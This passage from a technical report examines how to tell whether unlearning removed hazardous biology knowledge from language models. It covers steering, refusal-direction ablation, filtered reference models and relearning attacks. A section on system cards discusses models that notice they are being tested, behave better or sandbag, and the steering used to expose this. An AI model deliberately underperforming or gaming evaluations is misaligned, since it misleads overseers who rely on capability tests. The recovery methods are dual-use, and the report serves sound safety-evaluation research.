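| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |

The other two methods, gradient difference and an NPO variant called NPO-ILU, showed no confirmed recovery. Matched and random controls produced no significant gain, and MMLU scores stayed flat. This makes it unlikely that the recovery under RMU was a general effect of steering, although the random controls are weaker evidence than they seem, for the geometrical reason given above.

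Unchanged MMLU scores can't rule out a repair confined to biology. RMU disrupts a model mainly on hazardous text, so removing the disruption could restore its ability to guess at biology questions without restoring any hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' strong-filter model scored about 40% on the full exam with little of that knowledge. If Llama-3-8B would also score 40% without it, RMU's recovery would shrink from 57% to (53.9 − 40) / (73.2 − 40), or 42%, and IDK-AP's from 19% to 6%. Llama-3-8B may well guess better than the filtered model, which would shrink both further. RMU's gain probably still includes real knowledge, since 40% of the explanations for newly correct answers supported those answers, but IDK-AP's gain could be nearly all guessing.

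NPO had the largest recovery and is the hardest case to interpret, because the model wrote incoherent text whatever the input. NPO also leaves the four answer letters with similarly low scores, as Fan and colleagues found, so a small change can reorder them. The study reports NPO's best result from 16 combinations of layer and averaging method. But on an exam of this length, picking the highest of 16 scores would add only about two points by chance, and random reordering would leave the score near 25%. A rise of 30 points therefore suggests that the activations still carry information about the right letters. It doesn't show that the model can use that information to explain anything, so a developer who cares about usable help with biology shouldn't count it as a recovered capability.

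The study also tested whether the models were simply refusing. It built a refusal direction for each model and checked it on held-out harmful requests. Only ILU-RMU passed this check: removing the direction cut its refusals from 98% to 0%. Its WMDP-Bio score didn't recover, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 points. This negative result is persuasive because the positive control worked. In the RMU model, removing the direction only partly reduced refusals. The IDK-AP model already complied with most harmful prompts, so it had few refusals to remove, and the other three were too damaged for a meaningful test. For those five, the study leaves open whether refusal hides any of the knowledge.

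### Steering in system cards

A model that recognises a capability test might answer badly on purpose, which would make it look as if the capability had been removed. Developers already use steering to study a related problem, in which models behave better when they notice they are being tested. They report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's safety.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* is an early example of testing with steering. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that the model gave no misaligned responses in ordinary tests but mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic built its steering directions from sparse autoencoder features and from pairs of prompts that called a scenario real or fictional. Steering against these directions made the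 model mention testing less often. Steering against one raised misaligned behaviour to about 8%, while steering against another stopped the mentions without changing misaligned behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes another Anthropic card, which reports a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour after the company inhibited a "Testing vs. Conversation" vector.

A rise from zero to 8% shows that steering can bring out misaligned behaviour. To attribute the rise to lower awareness of testing, Anthropic would need to compare it with the rates under random and matched directions of the same size, and the bookshelf result is a reason to use both. The AISI researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* offers some support for the technique. It trained a model to add type hints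 (labels for the kind of data a program uses) to its code only during evaluations, so the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed.

More recent cards measure awareness in other ways. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of testing shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. A controlled steering test could provide that estimate.

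### How a missing control produces each error

Suppose a developer steers against a biology direction and the WMDP-Bio score falls from 64% to 30%. If random directions of the same size lower the score to 33% on average, only three of the 34 points are specific to the chosen direction, and the rest is disruption. Without that control, the developer would attribute the whole drop to the biology direction and wrongly report that the capability was gone. An evaluator makes the same error by steering an unlearned model, seeing no recovery, and concluding that the capability is gone without checking that the procedure or the chosen strength could have produced a recovery.

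A higher score under steering can wrongly suggest that the capability is still present. Steering may repair a damaged model enough for it to guess well, or push it towards an answer letter that happens to be correct more often. Testing the model on related but harmless biology questions, estimating the floor more accurately and shuffling the answer options all help to detect these effects. Steering with random directions also helps, if they disturb the model as much as the real direction does.

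Even a suppression test with every control in place can't show that the weights have lost anything, because steering at run time doesn't change them. Arditi and Chughtai note that a developer could make a projection permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can write along v. But such an edit may only stop the knowledge from reaching the output, so the developer would still need to test by other means whether the weights have lost it.

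A temporary intervention can, however, show that information is present. If an unlearned model scores well above the floor as soon as an evaluator projects out one direction, its weights already contained the information, even if the model outputs gibberish again when the intervention ends.

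## Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Ablation and steering both alter a model that has, or once had, the capability. A more direct way to find out how a model that never learned the capability behaves is to train one. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" for unlearning, because text that a model never saw can't have affected its weights. They put the phrase in quotation marks because they doubt that it fits capabilities as well as it fits records.

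With a reference model that never saw the data, the evaluator can measure the floor instead of estimating it. The reference's WMDP-Bio score already includes roughly what a model of its size would gain from guessing shortcuts without the relevant knowledge. The evaluator can also run every test on the reference that they run on the tested model, including fine-tuning. The value of the comparison depends on how closely the two models match in everything except the removed data.

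### Building the reference

O'Brien and colleagues built all their models to the design of Pythia 6.9B, an earlier open model with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of what they call annealing data. Half of the annealing data was more web text, and the rest was mostly academic papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions.

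In the first stage, the strong and weak filters both discarded every document with two or more blocklist terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents (about 35 million of 410 million). In the annealing stage, the strong filter applied the same rule and removed 9.36%, while the weak filter used a classifier that could override the blocklist and removed 4.96%.

If the filtered-out documents aren't replaced, the reference model trains on less data overall, and its low biology score might just reflect that. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained every model on the full 550 billion tokens, repeating some documents for the filtered models. For the weak filter, they also replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific writing about the same.

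### How the filtered models held up

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining.

Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, trains a model to turn its activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, even though that text contains little of the biology on the exam. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

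O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps isn't many, because anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands. They suspect that suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power. But the speed at which a model learns material it has never seen is what matters for choosing a baseline. If the filtered models had mastered the exam material within a few dozen steps, an evaluator could hardly have told whether a model was learning it or remembering it.

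The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone with the abstract in front of them. Given the abstracts, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract in the prompt. That is a useful safeguard, because it stops a user from pasting in the missing material. But a model that had never seen the material would behave differently, since it could copy an answer from the abstract. Without the filtered models for comparison, an evaluator might have interpreted this failure as especially thorough removal. None of the defences held when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

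### Filtering token by token

A harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous capability and wanted to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject. They tried two methods. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

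They measured the effect on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute spent on the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text}}$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. A model that cost $7,000 to train with token removal would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered one that cost $1.

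The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in step with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, a factor of about 870 in compute. An unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would be smaller than any in that range. The estimate is still good evidence of a very large effect, and the slowdown grew with model size under both kinds of filtering.

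Filtering was compared with RMU by fine-tuning each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical text until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. The RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the token-removal model, a third as many as the loss-masking model and two-thirds as many as the document-filtered model. Yet before this fine-tuning, the RMU model had a substantially higher loss on medical text than the others, so judging by predictions alone, it would have seemed to know the least about medicine.

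The 1.5-fold advantage of document filtering is much smaller than the tenfold one that O'Brien and colleagues report. The two studies used different subjects, safeguards and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But one likely reason for the gap is that Rathi and Radford's document filter left more of the unwanted text in place. A model trained on filtered data may therefore still be a poor reference.

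### Copying the reference's outputs

RMU doesn't try to imitate a never-trained model. Suppose an unlearning method did try, and succeeded almost perfectly. The Korean experiment described earlier tested this ideal case, and Lee and colleagues ran a second version with arithmetic:

1. Train an original model on English text plus problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.
2. Train a never-trained reference, which they call the oracle, without the multiplication and division.
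3. Train two other models to copy the oracle's outputs on both the wanted and the unwanted material. One starts from the original's weights and the other from random weights.
4. Fine-tune the oracle and both copies on the unwanted material for 500 steps. Repeat this at several learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and record the fastest relearning for each model.

In step 3, the copies minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

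$$D = \sum_{w} P_{\text{oracle}}(w) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{oracle}}(w)}{P_{\text{copy}}(w)}$$

The sum covers every possible next token w. D is zero only if the copy gives every token the same probability as the oracle, which is a much stricter requirement than an equal exam score. D fell close to zero for both copies.

As with Korean, the copy made from the original relearned much faster than the oracle, while the copy made from random weights was about as slow as the oracle.

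A toy model shows how identical outputs can hide such a difference. Let the output be a × b × x, where a and b are the only weights, and let the capability consist of answering 5x. One model has a = 0 and b = 5, because someone suppressed the capability by setting a to zero. The other never learned it and has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both answer 0 to every question, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Now fine-tune them on x = 1 with squared error. The gradient for a is

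$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}(ab - 5)^2 = 2b\,(ab - 5)$$

which is −50 for the suppressed model and −1 for the ignorant one. The first training step therefore moves a fifty times as far in the suppressed model, because b still has the value it needs.

In the Korean experiment, the copy made from the original might also have learned faster simply because the original had more training, two billion tokens against the oracle's one billion. The arithmetic version partly controls for this, since Lee and colleagues gave the oracle extra English text in place of the missing problems and trained it for as many steps as the original. The copy made from the original still relearned faster. Ideally, the comparison would also include a copy made from a second model that never saw the data but had just as much training, to show how much of a head start general training provides.

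Even a near-perfect match between the two models' outputs supports only a claim about ordinary use. To support a claim about the weights, the evaluator also has to compare how the models respond to fine-tuning.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, object that many papers compare unlearned and retrained models only on accuracy, which is a much weaker test than matching probabilities. Two models can each answer half the questions correctly but get different halves right. Naderloui and colleagues instead test examples individually, choosing ones that are especially hard to forget. After gradient-ascent unlearning, their attack detected up to 54% of the short text sequences it targeted, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They found that average-case tests had substantially underestimated how much trace of the data remained.

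### Turning the copy into a method

The copy made from random weights relearned slowly, which suggested a way to remove capabilities. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialised network to copy the resulting model's outputs. The new network never had the knowledge, so it can pick up only what those outputs reveal. In some cases, it relearned almost as slowly as the oracle.

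The result depended on which unlearned model was copied. On arithmetic, an unlearning method that made the model's answers as uncertain as possible kept accuracy at 80% on addition and subtraction and reduced it to 1.3% on multiplication and division. With RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%, and copying the RMU model gave weaker protection.

A cheaper version starts from damaged weights instead of wholly random ones:

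$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the unlearned model to discard. More damage made relearning slower but required more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a publicly available model, MMLU scores fell by almost five points on average. They attribute the drop to using too little text for the repair.

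A network that copies the unlearned model takes less compute to train than the reference, but it would be a poor guide to the floor because it also copies whatever the unlearning method got wrong. For example, if the unlearned model writes gibberish about viruses, the copy will too.

### Filters leak, and they also take too much

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set that included web pages. At that rate, if the training text contained, say, a million such documents, the blocklist would miss 20,000, nearly as many as the 24,453 papers in the WMDP forget set. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in otherwise English documents, so small leaks can matter. When they deliberately corrupted their filter's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

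Leaks may matter more in larger models, which can learn from fewer examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists this as an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering is effective against some capabilities, but notes that web text comes in many languages and that whether a document is harmful depends on its context.

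The blocklist also removed a lot of harmless text. Fewer than half of the documents it flagged in that test set were about the unwanted subject. Losing harmless biology text lowers the reference model's score and makes a false presence more likely, while leaked documents raise the score and make a false absence more likely.

An imperfect reference can therefore still support a firm conclusion in one direction. If the tested model outscores a reference that was trained on some of the dangerous material, some dangerous knowledge must remain. If it scores no higher than a reference whose filter also removed a good deal of ordinary biology, that is better evidence that the capability is gone than a match with a perfect reference would be. A developer who can afford two references could train one with a lenient filter and one with a strict filter. In O'Brien and colleagues' case, the choice of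 filter hardly matters on the fill-in exam, because both filtered models scored close to chance.

### Harmless data can teach the same skill

A model that never saw the dangerous data may still have the capability. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied a genome model whose developers had left a large class of viruses out of its training data. Fine-tuning on part of the excluded data improved the model's predictions for closely related groups it had still never seen, but helped much less with more distant groups. Even without fine-tuning, the model's activations contained some relevant signals.

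Casper and colleagues ask whether the same thing happens in language models, where harmless documents that pass every filter might together teach an unsafe skill. They also cite OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, though they suspect that the details of the filter matter. They say comparisons are hard because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

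An evaluator should test the reference model before relying on it. If it can do the dangerous task, either the filter failed or the harmless data was enough to teach it the task. In both cases, the model being evaluated could match the reference exactly and still be dangerous.

### No single model has "the capability removed"

Unlike a deletion request, a capability doesn't come with a list of files to remove. Bogen and colleagues argue that it rests on patterns spread across many documents, so somebody has to decide how far the removal should go.

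In their example, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might be enough, but it would take out far more than intended. They describe the choice of boundary as difficult, "if not arbitrary". They also point to CommonCanvas, an image model that could produce a picture of Mickey Mouse when prompted, even though the character appeared in its training data only in personal photographs.

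This objection seems right. It limits what the reference can prove, but the reference is still useful. An evaluator can still claim that a tested model is no more capable than one trained without any document that a particular filter flags. Other people can check that claim and argue about the filter. If two sensible boundaries lead to the same verdict, it matters little that each one is arbitrary.

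Evaluators also have to choose what replaces the removed data. They can use more web text or harmless science, or replace nothing and shorten the training run. Each option produces a different reference model, and none of them is what "would have happened". A failed attempt by O'Brien and colleagues to teach models false biology shows why the choice matters. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP forget set with false content and trained filtered models on the result, but the biology scores often rose. They suspect that the text sounded enough like biology to help the models exploit shortcuts in the exam. By the same reasoning, a reference model trained on harmless virology as replacement text may guess better than one trained on cookery, even if the two have the same dangerous knowledge. For WMDP-Bio, harmless biology seems the better choice, because the tested model has usually kept its ordinary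 biology too.

### Two runs of the same recipe

O'Brien and colleagues also compared four filtered models that used different combinations of strict and lenient filtering in the two training stages. In both pairs that differed only in the annealing filter, the model with the stricter filter scored higher on the robust questions, by 1.4 and 1.5 points. Removing more biology shouldn't help on a biology exam, so the cause was probably chance or the replacement documents. Both differences are smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 1.6 points for a score near 35% on 868 questions.

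Repeating the unlearning doesn't measure this kind of chance. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a common practice of training one original model and running the unlearning method on it several times, often three to ten. Suppose an evaluator trains I originals and unlearns each one J times. If chance in training and chance in unlearning contribute independently, the variance of the average result is

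$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearning}}}{I J}$$

With I = 1, increasing J does not shrink the training term. Suppose chance shifts a score by two points in training and one point in unlearning. Ten unlearning runs on one original then give an average with a standard error of 2.0 points, while two runs on each of five originals, which also produce ten unlearned models, give 0.9 points. The reference model also needs to be trained more than once, because a second reference might differ from the first at least as much as the tested model does.

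The order of training causes a more stubborn difference. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider models that learn from the same datasets in different orders and then unlearn one of them. They begin with linear regression, where gradient ascent on a forget set of k examples, with inputs X and answers y, updates the weights as follows:

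$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top (X\theta_{t-1} - y)$$

Here η is the step size. Write this out for two models and subtract one from the other. The answers y cancel, and the difference Δ between the models' weights follows

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \, \Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X$$

where I is now the identity matrix. In the directions that the forget set covers, M is positive, so any initial difference grows exponentially. If M is 0.1 in some direction, 50 steps multiply the difference there by about 117. Both models can't end up close to the same retrained reference, so a procedure that ignores the order of training can't be right for both.

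Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied unlearning to the dataset used to train it to refuse harmful requests. In an eight-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal data came first, but by only 2.9 when it came last. The effect on mathematics scores also varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

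The proof covers only methods that rely on the forget set alone, so it doesn't apply to RMU or gradient difference, which also use a retain set. The result gives evaluators a reason to train the reference through the same stages as the original, in the same order, and not to treat every mismatch as remaining knowledge, since a different training history can also produce one.

### When nobody can afford to retrain

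O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models for about five days on 128 high-end chips, and their computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. Those models are tiny by current standards. Filtering the data added less than 1% to the compute, so the expense comes from the second training run. Few developers would pay for a second run of a frontier model just to get a baseline.

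A developer who plans ahead may not need two full training runs. Rathi and Radford suggest that it would be fairly efficient to train a filtered model first and add the missing content to a copy later. That would produce both a reference model and one with the capability for little more than the cost of one run. However, the copy would have learned the dangerous material last, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this might change how it responds to unlearning.

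Small filtered models are another substitute. A developer can train a small original and a small filtered reference, apply the same unlearning method to the original, and measure how far it falls short of the reference. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so anyone can do this for biology at 6.9 billion weights without pretraining. Applying the result to a larger model is difficult. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, RMU's robustness fell faster with model size than filtering's did, so a small model would make RMU look better than it is at scale. Their models below 1.8 billion weights were also too weak for the medical exams to show whether filtering had worked, so the researchers had to rely on the loss on medical text. Training pairs at several sizes and fitting a trend line is therefore more informative than training one small pair.

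A reference model is very easy to produce when the facts are invented. A copy that was never trained on a fictional person's birth city cannot know it, as in Kaleem's experiment with GPT-2. The pretraining data needs no filtering, and there is little room for dispute about which facts to leave out. But the model learns invented facts in a short fine-tuning run after pretraining, whereas it learns real biology from thousands of documents during pretraining. Yu and colleagues found that the most recently learned material was usually the slowest to unlearn, so a method's results on invented facts may not predict how well it removes older knowledge. Those results are also weak evidence about how well it removes skills.

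An evaluator can also use real events from after a model's training cutoff. If the training text ends in June, it contains no coverage of a September election, so the model can serve as the reference for a copy trained on that coverage. Unlike invented facts, real events involve people and places already in the training data, which makes them more like the knowledge a developer would want to remove, but also easier to guess. A model trained on June opinion polls may well name the winner, so the evaluator should first measure the untouched model's score on every question. A surprisingly good score may also mean that the stated cutoff is imprecise and some of the coverage was already in the training data. As with invented facts, the copy is trained on the material late, through fine-tuning, so this substitute tests an unlearning method more than it tests any particular claim about dangerous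 knowledge from pretraining.

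## Fine-tuning on some facts to test for others

Suppose an unlearned model does no better than chance on some biology questions, but answers them well after an evaluator fine-tunes it on those same questions for 200 steps. The biology may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have learned it during fine-tuning, as any model could. Deeb and Roger point out that earlier tests of this kind had no reliable baseline, so nobody could tell whether a given number of steps meant that the information had been hidden or removed. A lower learning rate also increases the number of steps needed, whatever the model knows, and some defences aim to slow fine-tuning.

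The number of relearning steps is more informative when compared with the result for a model that was never trained on the data. *UNO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gave unlearned models and a retrained reference the same 50 relearning updates, then measured how often each produced the forgotten kind of image. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more than the reference, which suggests that traces of the data remained. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less. A model can't retain less of the data than one that was never trained on it, so the unlearning had probably made these models harder to train.

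For a language model, though, that comparison requires a second pretraining run. Deeb and Roger's test mostly avoids the need for one by measuring the model on facts left out of the fine-tuning.

### Holding some facts back

The test has five steps:

1. Choose facts that the original model knows and that are independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them still couldn't guess the last.
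2. Split them at random into two parts, T and V.
3. Unlearn both parts.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, with the right answers.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

Deeb and Roger call steps 4 and 5 retraining on T, or RTT. If the treatment only hid the facts in T and V, fine-tuning that undoes the hiding for T should undo it for V as well, because both sets received the same treatment. If the treatment removed the facts in V, fine-tuning on T can't restore them, because T contains no information about them. A high score on V is therefore evidence that the weights still contained the information.

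Earlier tests drew their fine-tuning examples from the same material as their test questions. Evaluators either used only a few examples, which made the test weak, or used more and risked teaching the model the answers. If the facts are independent of one another, evaluators can fine-tune on hundreds of them without teaching the model the answers to the test questions.

Deeb and Roger write the developer's goal as a contest with an attacker who has the unlearned weights and the facts in T:

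$$U^* = \arg\min_{U} \; \max_{\text{attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of } \text{attack}_T\big(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the original weights and U for the unlearning method. The best method leaves the least for the strongest attack to recover, and RTT is only one possible attack.

Psychologists knew of a similar effect in people. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which participants learned the letter positions on an unusual keyboard, forgot many of them, and then relearned some. They then remembered the other forgotten positions too. In a simple neural network, this happens because every association depends on all the weights, so relearning some associations moves the weights back towards values that also stored the others.

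### Four sets of facts

| Dataset | Contents | Why T shouldn't give away V |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major 20th-century events and their dates | The year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't reveal when Pac-Man came out |
| MMLU | Academic exam questions | T and V come from different subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity | Deeb and Roger removed questions that overlap or test skills |
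| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Chance alone determines each year |

The original WMDP would have been a poor choice because it contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about the same file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger dropped any question that a language model's text-similarity measure rated as too close to another. Their threshold was so strict that most of the dropped questions were not duplicates, and only 785 of the 3,260 questions remained.

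They divided the facts into five parts of 157 questions each. Four parts, or 628 questions, served as T and the remaining 157 as V. They ran each test twice with different choices of V, which gives a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference and RMU work as described at the start of this report. The third, random incorrect answer (RIA), trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as if it were true. They unlearned the facts from plain sentences but ran RTT with exam questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. For the main results, they used settings where the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep.

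### How much came back

Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the original model on T as well, and measured recovery as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

For knowledge from pretraining (every dataset except Random Birthdays), the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Harsher unlearning didn't help much. On Years, they made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, and RTT still brought back most of the forgotten dates. They also tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

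RepNoise, a defence designed to slow fine-tuning, adds noise to a model's activations on harmful text. RTT also worked against it, but only after Deeb and Roger searched more widely for effective fine-tuning settings.

### The two controls

RTT could produce a wrong result if fine-tuning on T taught the model something about V, or if it failed to recover facts that were still in the model. Deeb and Roger used the birthdays to check for both problems.

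RTT was run on a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, to test whether T taught anything about V. The model's highest score was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Luck may explain much of the difference, since this is the best of several noisy scores. Learning the 628 random birthdays in T evidently gives almost no help with the 157 in V.

To test whether RTT could bring out hidden facts, the researchers built a model that certainly still had them. They froze the second half of the model's layers and taught it the birthdays until it got 98% right, so it had to store what it learned in the first half. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference, the unlearning method, to the second, so the unlearning couldn't change the layers where the model had learned the birthdays.

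They also made the facts hard to uncover. The retain set consisted of random birthdays for other people, so the model couldn't just stop answering questions about birthdays and had to learn whose to hide. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and stayed at 82% on the ones to be kept. RTT quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten ones back to 83%, about the same as for birthdays the model had never learned to hide. It therefore seems to have undone the hiding almost completely.

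Both controls used invented birthdays, and neither shows what a model without the knowledge would score on WMDP-Deduped after the same fine-tuning. WMDP questions are easier to guess than birthdays, and fine-tuning might make a model better at guessing them. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised a model's score even on questions about invented people it had never seen.

### Three ways to measure recovery

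How much this matters depends on the measure. Suppose three models get the same fine-tuning and are then tested on held-out biology questions. The original model scores 64%, the tested model 52% (up from 27% before fine-tuning), and a never-trained reference 40%. The last column of the table shows the results if the tested model had reached only 41% after fine-tuning.

| Measure | Calculation | Tested model reaches 52% | Tested model reaches 41% |
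|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the original | 52 / 64 | 81% | 64% |
| Share of the gap recovered | (52 − 27) / (64 − 27) | 68% | 38% |
| Excess over the reference | (52 − 40) / (64 − 40) | 50% | 4% |

The ratio to the original is Deeb and Roger's recovery rate. The share of the gap was used earlier to measure recovery under steering. The excess over the reference is this report's own calculation, and it measures how much of the original model's advantage over an ignorant model the tested model still has.

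The tested model scores 41%, one point more than a reference model that never learned the biology. Its recovery rate is 64%, but the reference model's would be 63%. An evaluator who took 64% to mean that most of the knowledge had survived would report a false presence.

The share of the gap has a different fault. It depends on how badly the tested model did before fine-tuning. If unlearning had scrambled the model more, so that it started at 10% instead of 27% but still ended at 41%, the share would rise from 38% to 57%. Both models would have the same amount of biology knowledge after fine-tuning, but the more scrambled one would seem to have recovered more.

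The excess over the reference avoids both faults but is more sensitive to noise. With only 24 points between the original and the reference, an error of 5.5 points in the tested model's score changes the excess by 23 percentage points. An excess of 4%, or even 20%, is then indistinguishable from zero. Giving all three models the same questions helps, because an unusually easy set will raise all their scores.

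Deeb and Roger's conclusion also holds under a different measure. If the original model scored 64%, a recovery rate of 88% would put the tested model at 56.3%. Even against a reference that scored 40%, the tested model would keep 68% of the original's lead, so most of the knowledge would still be there.

Fine-tuning the original as well is important because fine-tuning can raise a score without restoring any knowledge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran RTT on versions of Llama-3.1-8B but did not fine-tune the original, which scored 64.0% on their biology questions. RTT raised the score of a model treated with gradient ascent from 29.0% to 69.0%, above the original's score, though unlearning surely hadn't taught the model any biology. The score is the average probability that a model gives to the right answer, so it rises when fine-tuning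 makes the model more confident, and the original's score would probably have risen too.

Their other results show why the rise in a score is a poor measure on its own. On cybersecurity questions, RTT raised one unlearned model's score by 17.0 points, to 37.2%, and another's by only 11.6 points, but to a higher final score of 43.3%. Xiao and colleagues recognise this problem and also compare models that had nearly equal scores before RTT.

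RTT raised the RMU model's biology accuracy from 26.7% to 49.8%, but raised the accuracy of a model treated with the most resistant method only from 22.8% to 26.4%. This apparently large improvement over RMU was measured on only about 29 biology questions in V, and without a reference model that was never trained on the facts, it's hard to say whether 26.4% is the floor.

### Why the knowledge comes back

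Xiao and colleagues trace the recovery to the directions in which a model's activations vary most from one text to another. These directions mostly carry what many texts have in common. They found that unlearning changes activations mainly along them, and that fine-tuning easily reverses the change. Using a linear approximation, they derive the share of the change that n steps of fine-tuning undo along a direction with variance σ²:

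$$\text{share undone} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 n}$$

where c is a constant. If fine-tuning has undone 95% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Because the facts in T and V share the high-variance directions, repairing those directions for T repairs them for V. The resistant method works by pushing the unlearning into low-variance directions instead.

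Pretraining also leaves structure that outlasts the behaviour it supports. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar. They then deleted some of the grammar's rules (half of them in one version) and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the deleted rules. But when a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still interpret it and predict what came next. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

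Luo and colleagues report that lowering the learning rate tenfold makes the behaviour disappear about ten times more slowly and the internal structure about a hundred times more slowly. They didn't study unlearning methods as such. But if unlearning works similarly, a developer who lowers the learning rate to protect the model's other abilities, and stops once the unwanted answers disappear, will leave even more of the underlying knowledge in place.

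### Facts that a model learned late

Random Birthdays gave a different result from the other datasets. The model had to learn those facts through fine-tuning, since they didn't exist before. RMU still had a high recovery rate on them, but gradient difference and RIA had rates below 35%.

That is even lower than it sounds. The original can't score above 100%, so the unlearned models scored below 35%, while the model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2%. The unlearned models' excess over that reference is therefore less than 6% of the original's. RTT also recovered the birthdays easily when Deeb and Roger had stopped gradient difference from changing the layers that stored them. Without that restriction, gradient difference therefore probably removed most of the birthdays.

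In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the facts after every method, which led to the opposite conclusion. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates. The summary in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* is based on the older data, so its statement that no technique came close to halving accuracy on any dataset no longer holds for the birthdays.

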